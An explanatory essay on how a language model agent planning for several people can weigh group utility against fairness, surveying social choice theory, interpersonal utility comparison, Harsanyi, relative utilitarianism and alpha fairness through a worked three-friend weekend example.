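# Balancing group utility against fairness when one plan must serve several people

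## What must an agent decide when it plans for several people?

Group planning means choosing one course of action for several people who want different things, as when a family books a holiday or a committee settles a budget. Economists and philosophers have studied the problem in social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one ranking, and in bargaining theory, the study of how to find an option that all the parties can accept. Computer scientists came to it later. In *Group modeling*, Masthoff describes a program from 1998 that chose the background music for a company gym based on the tastes of whoever was exercising there.

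Language model agents now face the same problem. In these systems, a large language model talks to users, calls tools such as calendars and booking sites, and acts towards a goal. When five friends ask such an agent to book one trip, it probably can't satisfy everyone's wishes. The plan with the highest total satisfaction may give one friend almost nothing they wanted, while a more equal plan may lower the total.

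### One weekend, three people

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal ask an agent to plan their weekend together. Plan A is a mountain hike, which Ana and Ben would love and Cal would barely tolerate. Plan B is a cabin by a lake. Plan C is a city trip that all three find acceptable but not exciting. Each person rates each plan from 0 to 10. We assume for now that an 8 from Ana means as much satisfaction as an 8 from Cal, and that a 0 means a weekend worth nothing.

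| Plan | Ana | Ben | Cal | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 1 | 20 | 90 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 7 | 4 | 19 | 224 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 125 | 5 |

A principal is a person on whose behalf an agent plans, here Ana, Ben or Cal. The agent may also talk to people who are not principals. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) gives the example of a procurement agent that negotiates with a vendor but owes its loyalty to the company it represents. Similarly, the owner of the lake cabin is not a principal and so has no column in the table, even if the agent exchanges more messages with the owner than with Cal.

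A plan is one course of action, possibly with many parts, that affects every principal. A utility is a number that measures how good a plan is for one principal, and a utility vector lists all the principals' utilities under one plan, such as (10, 9, 1) for the hike. Group utility is the sum or average of those utilities; both rank plans the same way if the group's size is fixed. An aggregation rule uses the principals' utilities or ratings to select a group plan.

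Maximizing the sum of the ratings selects A, with 20. Maximizing their product, which economists call Nash welfare, selects B, with 224. Maximin, the rule that picks the plan whose worst-off principal is best off, selects C, because no rating there falls below 5. These rules select different plans from the same ratings, and each has serious defenders, so the ratings alone cannot settle where the three friends go.

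When the plan changes from B to A, Ana and Ben each gain two points and Cal loses three. When it changes from B to C, Cal gains one point, Ana loses three and Ben loses two. Someone who thinks the hike is unfair to Cal may still think that Ana and Ben lose too much with the city trip.

The rules do not always disagree this much. In Masthoff's example of three viewers and ten television items, one item gets a 10 from two viewers and a 1 from the third. It ranks first under a simple vote, sixth under the sum and last under maximin. But another item, with ratings of 9, 9 and 8, ranks first under the product and maximin and ties for first under the sum. The choice of rule matters mainly when the group has no option that good.

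### How far Pareto dominance goes

Suppose the agent finds a fourth plan, worth (7, 6, 4). Nobody has reason to prefer it to B, which gives Ana and Ben one point more each and Cal the same. A plan is Pareto-dominated when another plan is worse for nobody and better for at least one person. The agent can discard such plans without favoring anyone or deciding whether Ana's points are worth as much as Cal's. It should do so explicitly, because maximin alone ranks this plan and B equally, since the lowest score in both is 4.

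Discarding dominated plans doesn't eliminate A, B or C, because every move between them makes somebody worse off. The Pareto principle "remains generally silent" on such moves, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*. A plan can therefore pass the test and still be terrible for one person, as long as every alternative is worse for somebody else. In Masthoff's television example, the test removes seven of the ten items, but one of the three left is the item that the third viewer rated 1.

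### Why sharing a plan differs from dividing goods

Much of the mathematics of fairness began with dividing things such as cakes, estates and household goods. *Markets for Public Decision-making* (2018) points out that in such problems each person's utility depends only on their own bundle, whereas a single public decision affects everybody. Ana's enjoyment of the hike doesn't reduce Ben's, but the agent has no separate piece to give Cal.

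Sharing one plan also rules out a popular test of fairness, envy-freeness. A division of goods is envy-free if nobody would rather have another person's bundle. Conitzer, Freeman and Shah (2016), in *Fair Public Decision Making*, imagine a couple choosing a restaurant, where Alice likes Italian food and Bob likes Indian. If they go for Indian, Alice is unhappy, but envy has no clear meaning here because trading places with Bob would leave her with the same dinner. Losing this test matters because it requires only each person's own ranking of the bundles, so someone dividing goods can check for envy without comparing Ana's satisfaction with Cal's. Someone choosing a shared weekend needs another standard, and several of the obvious candidates do require that comparison.

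Formally, dividing goods is a special case of choosing a shared plan. In *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions*, Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues (2026) treat each way of handing out the goods whole as one possible outcome for the group. With three people and four goods, there are 3⁴, or 81, such outcomes. A lottery over these outcomes stands in for dividing a good into fractions. Any guarantee that holds for shared plans in general therefore also holds for dividing goods, but a guarantee proved only for dividing goods may fail for shared plans.

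Planning for a group is harder still when the plan imposes burdens. For a shared benefit, one can ask whether some subgroup, using only its proportional share of influence, could get its members something better. Cookson and colleagues show that this question does not make sense for shared burdens, such as the site of a landfill, because whatever the subgroup picks also burdens people outside it.

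Groups can loosen the constraint by taking turns or splitting up. If a film follows the dinner, Alice can choose one and Bob the other. The group can also separate for an afternoon and follow different plans, but this loses some of the point of going together. *GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 650 group trips for testing language model agents, penalises that loss. It lets an agent divide the travellers but deducts K − 1 points from the group's total for each split into K subgroups.

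### What "fair" can mean

If Ben tells the agent to "just make it fair", he has not yet told it very much.

He may mean equal outcomes, where everyone ends up with the same utility. That favours C. The philosopher John Broome has a comparative theory of this kind, which Piller sets out in *Treating Broome Fairly*. It says that fairness requires treating equal claims equally. Giving everybody nothing would meet that requirement perfectly. Broome accepts this, and holds that a plan's benefits can outweigh its unfairness.

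He may instead mean priority to the worst-off, the view that a gain matters more the worse off its recipient is. On this view, how badly Cal does matters, but the gap between Ana and Cal doesn't matter in itself. Absolute priority implies maximin, which selects C, while a weaker priority can favour B.

A more modest standard is to give each person a proportional share, which Conitzer and colleagues define, for n people, as 1/n of the utility that person would get by deciding everything alone. Ana's best plan is worth 10 to her, Ben's 9 and Cal's 5, so their shares are about 3.3, 3 and 1.7. Plan A fails because it leaves Cal with 1. Plans B and C both pass, so the standard cannot be used to choose between them. Its appeal is that it compares each person's utility only with their own best case. But no planner can always meet it. If Alice gets nothing from Indian food and Bob gets nothing from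 Italian, a single dinner of either kind leaves one of them short of their share.

The agent could also equalise chances by tossing a coin between A and C, which would give each of the three friends a one-half chance of their favourite. The case for such lotteries goes back to an objection by the economist Peter Diamond. A planner who looks only at expected totals must be indifferent between handing a prize to one of two people and tossing a coin for it, yet the toss seems fairer. In Piller's account, Broome's theory makes the lottery second best because it equalises chances but leaves the results unequal. Piller imagines siblings who cannot agree on a Sunday outing and would each rather stay at home than watch the other win the draw.

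The coin is a poor choice for this weekend anyway, because B gives utilities of (8, 7, 4), which dominate the coin's expected utilities of (7.5, 7, 3). *Fair mixing* (Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2017) shows that a mixture of undominated outcomes can be wasteful in this way even when people only like or dislike each outcome. The paper still calls choosing one fixed outcome "prima facie unfair", but that judgement concerns frequent, low-stakes decisions, such as the times of a club's weekly meetings, where a mixture can be an actual rota. Cal gets only one weekend, and losing the coin toss would mean spending it on the hike.

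Finally, Ben may mean an equal say, which is a standard for the procedure rather than the result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* entry, Peter Singer and Jeremy Waldron argue that equal influence is a fair compromise among people who each want to run their shared life their own way. If the friends vote, A beats either alternative two to one. The entry also raises the standard worry about persistent minorities, who lose vote after vote. If Ana and Ben always like the same things, Cal will have a bad time most weekends despite having an equal say.

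Anyone who measures fairness has to choose among these meanings, even if the choice looks technical. Cheng and colleagues divide the lowest utility in the group by the highest and multiply by 100. On the friends' ratings, A would score 10, B 50 and C 100. A miserable weekend worth 1 to each friend would also score 100, so the formula measures equality of outcomes and must be used with a separate measure of group utility.

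### From wishes to a plan

Any agent that plans for a group must learn the principals' preferences, put them on a scale, apply a rule to combine them, and then search for a feasible plan. Each step can go wrong in a different way.

Learning what people want is hard because they leave much of it unsaid. In Cheng and colleagues' simulation, travellers reveal one to three preferences at the start, then speak only when the agent addresses them or when something violates a strong preference. Preferences can also depend on who else is present. Masthoff gives the example of a teenager who happily watches a programme with younger siblings but would not want to watch it with friends. Similarly, a rating that Cal gave when planning a trip alone may not hold for a trip with Ana and Ben.

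The agent must also decide how to compare ratings from people who use scales differently. Masthoff notes that a 7 from a habitual grumbler may be higher praise than a 9 from someone who likes everything. These habits can change the outcome. If Cal used numbers twice as large for the same wishes, B would have the highest total instead of A. Cheng and colleagues give every traveller two points for a satisfied "must" and one for a satisfied "prefer". This makes the scoring reproducible, but it assumes that one person's "must" is worth as much as another's.

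To combine the numbers, the agent needs an aggregation rule, and current models do not come with one. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, trace the gap to training. The usual data format has a single role for "the user", and the usual reward compresses preferences into one number, so nothing in the process teaches a model how to arbitrate between principals. Without an explicit rule, they warn, a model may favour whoever words a request most assertively. They write the agent's task as

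maximise w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + w_N U_N(a), over the feasible actions a,

where Uᵢ is the utility of principal i and wᵢ is that principal's weight. The feasible actions are those that respect the group's rules on authority and privacy.

This formula states the task clearly, but the result depends heavily on the weights. If Ana's and Ben's weights stay at 1, the best plan switches from A to B when Cal's weight rises above 4/3, and from B to C when it rises above 5. Any of the three weekends can therefore be the best plan, depending on a number that somebody has to supply. Yang and colleagues take the weights as given. They test whether models follow an explicit policy and leave the general problem of combining preferences to future work. Equal weights are a natural default, but not the only option. Masthoff suggests, for example, that a viewer might deserve a bit more satisfaction on their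 birthday.

A three-row table is misleading mainly because it hides how large the search is. A weekend with ten time slots and five options for each allows nearly ten million plans before train times rule any out. The difficulty of the search also depends on the rule. If the slots are independent and utilities add up across them, the agent can maximise the sum one slot at a time. It cannot do that for the product, because the weight of Cal's enjoyment on Sunday depends on how much Cal enjoyed Saturday. Conitzer and colleagues show that finding the plan with the highest Nash welfare is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The same is true of leximin, the refinement of maximin that breaks ties by looking at the next-worst-off person.

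Finding a feasible plan is itself a serious obstacle. Every model that Cheng and colleagues tested produced a valid itinerary less than 12% of the time, where a valid itinerary had to pass all nine checks on matters such as transport, lodging and timing. A weak search also distorts the choice between utility and fairness. An agent that never finds the lake cabin will offer the friends only the hike and the city trip, and they will conclude that sparing Cal lowers group utility by five points, when the cabin would lower it by only one.

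## Can one person's satisfaction be compared with another's?

The weekend table assumes that an 8 from Ana means as much satisfaction as an 8 from Cal. Economists have long doubted that anyone could check this. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, the 1950 article that launched modern social choice theory, Kenneth Arrow noted that his colleagues had responded to the problem by falling back on the Pareto principle, which is too weak to guide policy. It is also too weak to choose among A, B and C.

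### What one person's numbers mean

Ana's ratings can have a precise meaning without reference to anyone else. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive such ratings from a person's choices between lotteries. Ana likes the hike (A) best and the city trip (C) least. The agent asks her what chance of getting the hike, and otherwise the city trip, would be as good as getting the lake cabin (B) for certain. Suppose she answers 60%. If the hike is a 10 and the city trip a 5, the cabin must be 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8.

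The method works for anyone whose preferences over lotteries meet a few conditions. The person can rank any two lotteries, and the rankings contain no cycles. Tiny changes in the odds don't reverse a strict preference. Mixing two lotteries with the same chance of a third doesn't change which one the person prefers. Such a person chooses as if maximising the expected value of a utility function, known as von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utility.

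Ana's 60% describes her preferences, but the 10 and the 5 were arbitrary. If the hike is set at 100 and the city trip at 50, the cabin gets 80, and every prediction about her choices stays the same. In general, if u describes a person's choices, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b. The scale's zero and unit are therefore arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. Changing them doesn't affect ratios of differences, so for Ana the step from the city trip to the cabin is always one and a half times the step from the cabin to the hike.

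So Cal's 1, 4 and 5 could just as well be 10, 40 and 50. The choice between them changes what the group does:

| Plan | Sum | Sum, Cal × 10 | Lowest | Lowest, Cal × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 29 | 1 | 9 |
| B | 19 | 55 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 15 | 60 | 5 | 5 |

Multiplying Cal's numbers by ten moves the highest sum from the hike to the city trip, even though nothing about Cal has changed. Maximin switches from the city trip to the hike, because Cal no longer looks like the worst-off person on the hike. The city trip still has the higher product, since every product grows tenfold. But the product depends on where zero is set. If 10 is added to each of Cal's original numbers, the hike wins by 990 to 784. Bargaining theory avoids the need for a common scale by setting each person's zero at what they have if talks fail.

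### Arrow's theorem

One might hope to avoid all this by using only rankings. Arrow asked what a rule for combining rankings should satisfy, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* entry lists his conditions:

- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a complete group ranking without cycles.
- If everybody prefers one plan to another, so does the group.
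- The group's ranking of two plans depends only on how people rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA).
- Nobody is a dictator, whose strict preferences always become the group's.

With three or more plans, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting fails because its results can form a cycle. If Ana ranks the plans A, B, C, Ben ranks them B, C, A and Cal ranks them C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

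Arrow's rules used only rankings. Amartya Sen proved that adding strengths of preference is not enough on its own to avoid Arrow's impossibility result. Under IIA, a rule must compare two plans using only people's utilities for those two, and with only two plans, vNM utility carries no more information than a ranking. For example, changing the zero and unit of Ana's scale turns her 10 for the hike and 8 for the cabin into 10 and 0, which represent the same preferences. The strength of her preference for the hike over the cabin can be measured only relative to a third plan.

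Comparing people's satisfaction removes the impossibility. If the agent can compare levels, and so knows that Cal on the hike is worse off than Ana in the city, maximin meets all the conditions. If it can compare gains and losses between people, maximizing the sum does too. Even a shared zero point is enough for a cruder rule that counts how many people fall below it. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026), which applies this theory to automated control, treats Arrow's result as a consequence of a "restricted informational basis". Sensible group decisions are still possible under the theorem, but a designer who wants one must either compare people or relax one of the conditions.

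### Harsanyi's weighted sum

In 1955 John Harsanyi reached a more constructive result by considering risk. He assumed that each person's preferences over lotteries, and the planner's, satisfy the vNM conditions, and that the planner is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everybody else is. The planner's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant.

The three friends can illustrate the idea behind a proof in Peitler and Schlag's *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2024). Suppose a plan D is worth (7.5, 7, 3), which for each friend is exactly halfway between the hike and the city trip. All three are then indifferent between D and a coin toss between A and C. The planner must be indifferent as well, and so values D halfway between A and C. Any weights that reproduce the planner's values for A, B and C therefore also give the right value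 for D, because D is halfway between A and C for the planner and for every friend. With three people, at most four plans can be independent of one another in this sense, so the argument extends to a list of any length.

Harsanyi's theorem leaves the weights open. A stronger Pareto condition makes them positive, but a planner could still almost ignore a person with "bad taste", or give extra weight to someone whose preferences are unlike everybody else's, as Börgers and Choo (2017) point out in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*. Choosing weights is the same as choosing units, since giving Cal a weight of ten multiplies Cal's numbers by ten. Harsanyi tells the agent to add utilities, but the agent still has to find out how many units of Ana's utility equal one unit of Cal's.

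His theorem also assumes that everybody agrees on the probabilities. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) raises this caveat when applying the theorem to the reward functions of AI agents.

### Is it a sum of well-being?

Harsanyi thought he had given a new foundation for utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being. Sen replied that he had shown "only linearity", and the economist John Weymark later developed the objection. Von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) utility describes how people choose between lotteries, and nothing in Harsanyi's premises connects it to how well their lives go.

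The difference between well-being and vNM utility can change which plan is chosen. Suppose the friends' ratings measure well-being, but all three friends dislike risk, so that the vNM utilities that fit their choices are the square roots of their ratings. The hike has the highest total well-being, at 20 against 19 for the cabin, but the cabin has the highest sum of vNM utilities, at 7.47 against 7.16 for the hike. A planner who follows Harsanyi with equal weights would pick the cabin, which a utilitarian should reject in favor of the hike.

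Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, start from a utilitarian planner who ranks riskless outcomes by adding up well-being. They assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that respects Harsanyi's premises. They prove that, if the outcomes are varied enough, well-being must then coincide with vNM utility, apart from each person's zero and a common unit. No such extension exists in the square-root example. All three friends prefer a certain 4.9 points each to a coin toss between 10 each and 0 each, but a planner who maximises the expected total chooses the coin toss. Utilitarians who keep well-being and vNM utility apart therefore have to overrule people in cases like this, or give up expected utility for the group. Some may be willing to, but it's a real drawback.

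Greaves gives a more radical reply in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. She argues that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" did not pick out one definite quantity, so Harsanyi had no independent scale to confuse with vNM utility. On her view, he proposed a way to make the scale precise, and the quarrel is "a semantic storm in a teacup". This is plausible at least for weekend trips. If Ana says one improvement is one and a half times as large as another, it's hard to see what she could mean other than something about the risks she would take for it. But Greaves accepts a separate criticism, that Harsanyi established at most a weighted utilitarianism, and the agent lacks the weights.

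### Looking for a common unit

Economists often measure consumers' gains in money and add them up. Peitler and Schlag illustrate the bias in this method with a monopolist who sells to students and adults. If the firm can charge each group its own price, students gain $10,000 in total and adults $61,250. Under a uniform price, students gain $2,500 and adults $80,000. The money total is higher under the uniform price, yet students drop from 25% to about 6% of the most they could gain, while adults rise only from 25% to about 33%. If the groups are equally large, adding these percentages favours separate prices instead.

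Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, define a common unit more broadly, as any change in the outcome that can be described without mentioning preferences and that raises everybody's utility by the same amount wherever they start. They don't claim that such a unit measures what people feel. They show that in a sufficiently varied group whose members maximise expected utility, only vNM utilities, their logarithms and certain mixtures of the two can share a unit. This partly answers Weymark, who held that using vNM utilities instead of some other transformation was arbitrary. When the prizes are amounts of money, Harsanyi's sum, Nash welfare and the 0-to-1 scaling described below are all sums of comparable utilities and differ only in the unit.

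Which unit to use is still an open question, and the choice can change which plan the sum selects. Suppose a lottery with a 45% chance of the hike and a 55% chance of the city trip is replaced with the cabin. On the original ratings, Ana gains 0.75, Ben 0.2 and Cal 0.8. If the agent rescales the utilities so that this swap is worth one unit to each of them, Ben's weight becomes the largest and the sum selects the hike. If the odds are 30% and 70% instead, the gains are 1.5, 0.8 and 0.2, so Cal's weight becomes the largest and the sum selects the city trip. Both units are legitimate by Caradonna and Raines's definition.

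### From each person's worst to their best

Relative utilitarianism rescales each person's utilities so that their worst option is 0 and their best is 1, then adds them across people. Ana's utilities for A, B and C become 1, 0.6 and 0; Ben's become 1, 0.5 and 0; and Cal's become 0, 0.75 and 1. The sums are 2.0, 1.85 and 1.0, so option A, the hike, has the highest total. Ana's 0.6 is her answer to the lottery question, which is why multiplying anyone's ratings by ten no longer has any effect.

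In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) proved that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies a weakened set of Arrow's axioms. They mainly removed the part of independence of irrelevant alternatives that prevents the group's ranking from responding to strengths of preference.

Peitler and Schlag locate the weak point more exactly by separating two requirements in Arrow's framework. Their version of IIA forbids the planner to consider people's preferences over plans outside the menu of available plans. Menu independence, which Arrow assumed without stating it, requires that removing a plan from the menu not change the ranking of the rest. No rule satisfies both along with vNM rationality for the planner, a strong Pareto condition and anonymity, which requires the planner to ignore who holds which preferences. Relaxing either IIA or menu independence slightly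 leaves exactly one rule.

A planner who keeps IIA but relaxes menu independence gets menu-contingent utilitarianism, which scales each person's utilities from 0 to 1 over the current menu and adds them. Removing a plan must still leave the ranking of the others unchanged if every person is indifferent between it and some lottery over the remaining plans. A plan can affect how the others rank only if it is better or worse for somebody than everything else on the menu.

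If the planner keeps menu independence and relaxes IIA in the same way, the result is setting-contingent utilitarianism, which scales utilities over every plan possible in the setting, available or not. Both theorems require at least 2n + 4 possible plans for n people, or ten for the three friends.

The equal weights come from imagining three extreme plans, each the best for one friend and the worst for the other two. A planner who ignores names has no reason to rank one above another, and being indifferent among them means weighting the 0-to-1 utilities equally. In doing so, the planner compares satisfaction between people, treating the distance from Ana's worst to her best as equal to Cal's.

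Another normalisation makes each person's utilities add up to one, which is the standard assumption in much of computer scientists' work, according to *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019). On the friends' ratings this gives 0.96 for A, 1.08 for B and 0.96 for C, so the cabin wins. Two respectable ways of giving everyone equal weight therefore select different plans for the weekend.

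### When a plan nobody wants changes the winner

Suppose Cal mentions a cousin who needs help moving house that weekend. This plan, E, is worth 0 to Ana, 0 to Ben and 3 to Cal. Both B and C dominate it, so no sensible rule would choose it. But adding it to the menu changes the scaled sums:

| Plan | Ratings | Sum without E | Sum with E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 9, 1) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B | (8, 7, 4) | 1.85 | 2.33 |
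| C | (5, 5, 5) | 1.0 | 2.06 |
| E | (0, 0, 3) | – | 0.5 |

With E added, the cabin now scores higher than the hike. E is much worse for Ana and Ben than their previous worst option, so it widens their ranges and makes each point on their original ratings count for less. Before E was added, moving from the hike to the cabin lowered their combined score by 0.9 and raised Cal's by 0.75. Now the same move lowers their combined score by 0.42 and still raises Cal's by 0.75.

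*Quantifying Inefficiency* (Gonczarowski and Segev, 2024) reports that Arrow thought this sensitivity to dominated options made the rule "extremely unsatisfactory". The paper derives a rule that scales utilities only over undominated options and lotteries. Under that rule the hike wins with or without E, though the cabin is only 0.05 per person behind. This fixes the problem only partly, because if the house move were worth 6 to Cal, it would be undominated and the cabin would win again, even though Ana and Ben would still hate the move.

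An example by Pearce, retold by Peitler and Schlag, supports letting context matter. A planner must choose between two outcomes for five children. Four of them prefer the first, where they get 1,001 toys each instead of 1,000. The fifth child dies in the first outcome and lives in the second. Nobody would decide this by counting how many children prefer each outcome, but seeing why requires a comparison with other outcomes, such as one in which one of the four dies. In an example from Sen, the set of available options itself affects the choice. A polite guest may leave the last apple in the bowl, yet take one if there are two.

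The children's case shows that people's preferences over unavailable outcomes are still informative. Similarly, by learning how much Ana and Ben dislike moving furniture, the agent learns that a city trip is far from the worst outcome they can imagine. This is true whether or not the cousin still needs help, so if it is a reason to choose the cabin, it remains one after the cousin hires a van. For A and B, that favours scaling across the whole setting. Sen's guest, however, cares about what taking the apple means, and nothing comparable seems to happen when E joins the list.

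One problem with setting-contingent utilitarianism is that someone has to decide what counts as possible. Dhillon and Mertens assume a "universal" set wide enough to include each person's best and worst alternatives. If that set includes a weekend in hospital, the differences between three pleasant trips nearly vanish, and the weights depend on how each friend regards hospitals. Peitler and Schlag concede that a planner free to tailor the context could justify almost any choice. They recommend the menu version for bargaining, where people want a fair share of what is achievable, and the setting version for policymakers, who face a series of decisions and need to be consistent. An agent that plans for the same friends every month looks more like the policymaker. It should settle the range of options before anyone proposes trips, because otherwise Cal could get the group to choose a cabin by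 suggesting something extreme, such as moving house, that changes the weights.

### Should a person who is hard to please count for more?

Scaling each person's ratings from 0 to 1 gives people who hardly care as much influence as people who care a lot. If Ben rates the hike 5.1 and the other two options 5, his utilities become 1, 0 and 0. If he rates all three 5, he has no influence.

Adding up satisfaction scores also favours people who are hard to please. Suppose Ana rates her first-choice restaurant 1 and her second choice 0.9, while Cal rates Ana's second choice 1 and everywhere else 0. Cal's restaurant has the higher total, 1.9 to 1, so they go there. On one evening that seems right, because Ana loses so little. But if it happens every time, Ana never gets her first choice, because she is easier to please.

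The problem is worse when some people have expensive tastes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Daniel Hausman's doubt that it is fair to treat a modest person content with cheap food as equal in welfare to someone satisfied only by caviar. The entry suggests that measuring resources, or what people are able to do, may avoid some of this difficulty. The group would then have to ask why Cal can enjoy only one restaurant. A severe allergy and a refined palate can produce the same utilities, so a rule that uses only utilities cannot distinguish them, although most people would think that someone with the allergy has a stronger claim on the group.

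## How much should the worst-off person count, and what does that cost?

Suppose the friends agree that a point means the same for each of them and that 0 means a weekend worth nothing. They still have to decide how much Cal's 1 on the hike matters next to Ana's 10 and Ben's 9. Economists express such decisions as social welfare functions, formulas that turn a utility vector into a single score for the plan.

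### From the sum to the minimum

Adding up utilities gives every point of satisfaction the same weight, whoever gets it, which defenders of the sum see as a kind of equality. The sum is also higher when money is divided evenly, if each extra euro does less for a person than the one before. For example, if satisfaction is the square root of the money received, splitting €200 evenly between two people gives a total of 20, while giving it all to one of them gives about 14. But the sum doesn't depend on how evenly satisfaction itself is distributed, so the vectors (7, 7, 7) and (10, 10, 1) both score 21.

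At the other extreme, maximin ranks plans only by their lowest utility. Leximin breaks maximin's ties by comparing the second worst-off person, then the third, and so on, so it never selects a dominated plan.

Between the sum and maximin lies a family of functions called alpha fairness, which Chen and Hooker (2021), in *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model*, compare with a dozen or so alternatives. For a number a of at least 0, the score is

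W = [u₁^(1−a) + u₂^(1−a) + … + uₙ^(1−a)] / (1 − a).

At a = 0, the score is the sum of utilities. At a = 1, the formula divides by zero, so we use its limit. Subtracting 1/(1 − a) from each person's term doesn't change how plans rank, and the result, (u^(1−a) − 1)/(1 − a), approaches log u as a approaches 1. The score at a = 1 is therefore the sum of the logarithms. The plan with the highest sum of logarithms also has the highest product of utilities, so this is Nash welfare, which engineers call proportional fairness. As a grows further, the lowest utility dominates the score. At a = 10, Cal's 4 accounts for 99% of the cabin's score, and as a goes to infinity, the family approaches maximin.

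By the friends' ratings, the hike is the best plan when a is below about 0.22, the cabin when a is between about 0.22 and about 5.35, and the city trip when a is higher.

Chen and Hooker give a way to interpret these numbers. If one person has utility u and a better-off person has v, a small gain for the first makes up for a loss (v/u)^a times as large for the second. At the cabin Ana has twice Cal's utility, so the rate is 2^a. When a is 1, a gain of a tenth of a point for Cal justifies taking two tenths from Ana. When a is 0.22, the rate is 1.16, and when a is 5.35, it is about 41. A friend who uses this family to defend the city trip must think it worth taking about 41 units of utility from Ana to give Cal one. Someone who defends the hike must object to taking even 1.2. Most people probably fall in between, which is a good argument for the cabin.

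Chen and Hooker are more sceptical. They see no meaning in a beyond this rate, and no obvious way to tell which rate suits a given problem. Still, people can more easily say how much Ana should give up for Cal than choose an exponent.

Once a reaches 1, a single zero gives a plan the lowest possible score. At a = 1, the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a plan worth (10, 10, 0) does no better than one worth (0, 0, 3), and both lose to (1, 1, 1). *Introducing fairness in Norwegian air ambulance base location planning*, which compares ways of placing helicopter bases to serve 428 municipalities, recommends an a just below 1 to keep most of the fairness of Nash welfare without this sensitivity to zeros. At 0.9, for example, (1, 1, 1) still wins, but (10, 10, 0) beats (0, 0, 3).

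Chen and Hooker raise another objection to values of 1 and above. With two people and a = 1, the vector (5, 5) scores the same as (0.25, 100) or (0.025, 1,000), so perfect equality scores no better than arbitrarily extreme inequality. The objection has less force when ratings stop at 10, because the most unequal vector that matches (5, 5) is then (2.5, 10). It also has less force at a = 2, where the poorer person in any vector that matches (5, 5) has more than 2.5, however rich the other becomes. The sum avoids the objection because it limits how large the gap can get, but it ranks (0, 10) level with (5, 5), so someone worried about the worst-off person has little reason to prefer it.

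### Rawls, Harsanyi and the case for maximin

The best-known defence of maximin comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. In Chen and Hooker's summary, Rawls held that people could rationally accept being the worst-off person only if the worst-off person would be even worse off under any other arrangement.

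Harsanyi used nearly the same thought experiment to defend maximising average utility. He argued that someone who might turn out to be anybody should assume an equal chance of being each person and maximise expected utility. If the friends did not know which of them they would be, the hike would offer each an expected 6.7, the cabin 6.3 and the city trip 5. In a 1975 critique of Rawls, Harsanyi imagined a New Yorker with a dull, badly paid job who is offered a much better one in Chicago, but would have to take a flight that has a small chance of crashing. A person who judged each choice only by its worst outcome would have to stay in New York.

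The dispute is over whether people behind such a veil should use probabilities at all. Rawls thought they had no basis for assuming equal odds. He also thought that some societies would leave people at the bottom with lives nobody could accept, and that a decent guaranteed minimum would make further gains much less important. These are serious reasons for caution when designing a constitution, but they hardly apply to planning a weekend away. Rawls intended the principle for basic institutions and for goods that any rational person would want, such as income and liberties, so using it to rank holidays by satisfaction needs a separate defence.

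Harsanyi's argument supports the sum only if the ratings are vNM utilities. If the ratings measure well-being instead, friends who dislike risk may well choose the cabin behind the veil.

Maximin also puts no limit on what others must give up. Chen and Hooker show this with a shared budget. To put numbers on it, suppose the friends have €600. A point costs €10 for Ana or Ben, up to 10 points each, and €100 for Cal. Maximin spends €500 on Cal and €50 on each of the others, so everyone gets 5 points. Spending €100 each on Ana and Ben would give them 10 points each and leave €400 for Cal, who would get 4. Maximin rules this out because Cal would lose one point, even though Ana and Ben would gain ten between them.

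Now suppose that nothing can raise Cal above 1. Under maximin, it is enough to give everybody 1 point, which costs €120, and there is no reason to spend the other €480. Leximin fixes this absurdity by then raising Ana and Ben to 10. But it still has the first problem, since it too selects (5, 5, 5) whenever that is possible.

### Priority or equality?

The philosopher Derek Parfit used the term "priority view" for the idea that it matters how badly Cal does, but not how large the gap is between Cal and Ana. He compared being badly off to being at a high altitude, where people struggle to breathe and would struggle just as much if nobody lived lower down.

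Alpha fairness with a finite a above 0 is a precise version of the view. The function has a separate term for each person, and each extra point of utility adds less to that term than the one before. The weight of Ana's points relative to Cal's therefore doesn't depend on how well off Ben is.

Parfit used the view to escape the levelling-down objection. If equality is good in itself, then making Ana and Ben as miserable as Cal improves matters in one respect, even though it helps nobody. Many people find that impossible to believe. Egalitarians such as Larry Temkin reply that an outcome can be worse in some respect without being worse for anyone, and that levelling down is still wrong overall because the losses outweigh the gain in fairness. Broome's position that a fair plan can be a bad one is similar. The reply is coherent, but its defenders must then say how much lost satisfaction equality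 is worth, which is the question the friends are trying to answer.

The priority view has its own problem, which Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve raised in 2009. An agent planning for Cal alone might have to choose between a certain utility of 4.5 and a coin toss that yields either 9 or 1. If these are vNM utilities, Cal prefers the toss, because its expected value is 5. An agent that maximises the expected logarithm treats the toss as equal to a certain 3, so it chooses the safe option. It overrules Cal for the sake of the worst-off, even though Cal is the only person affected.

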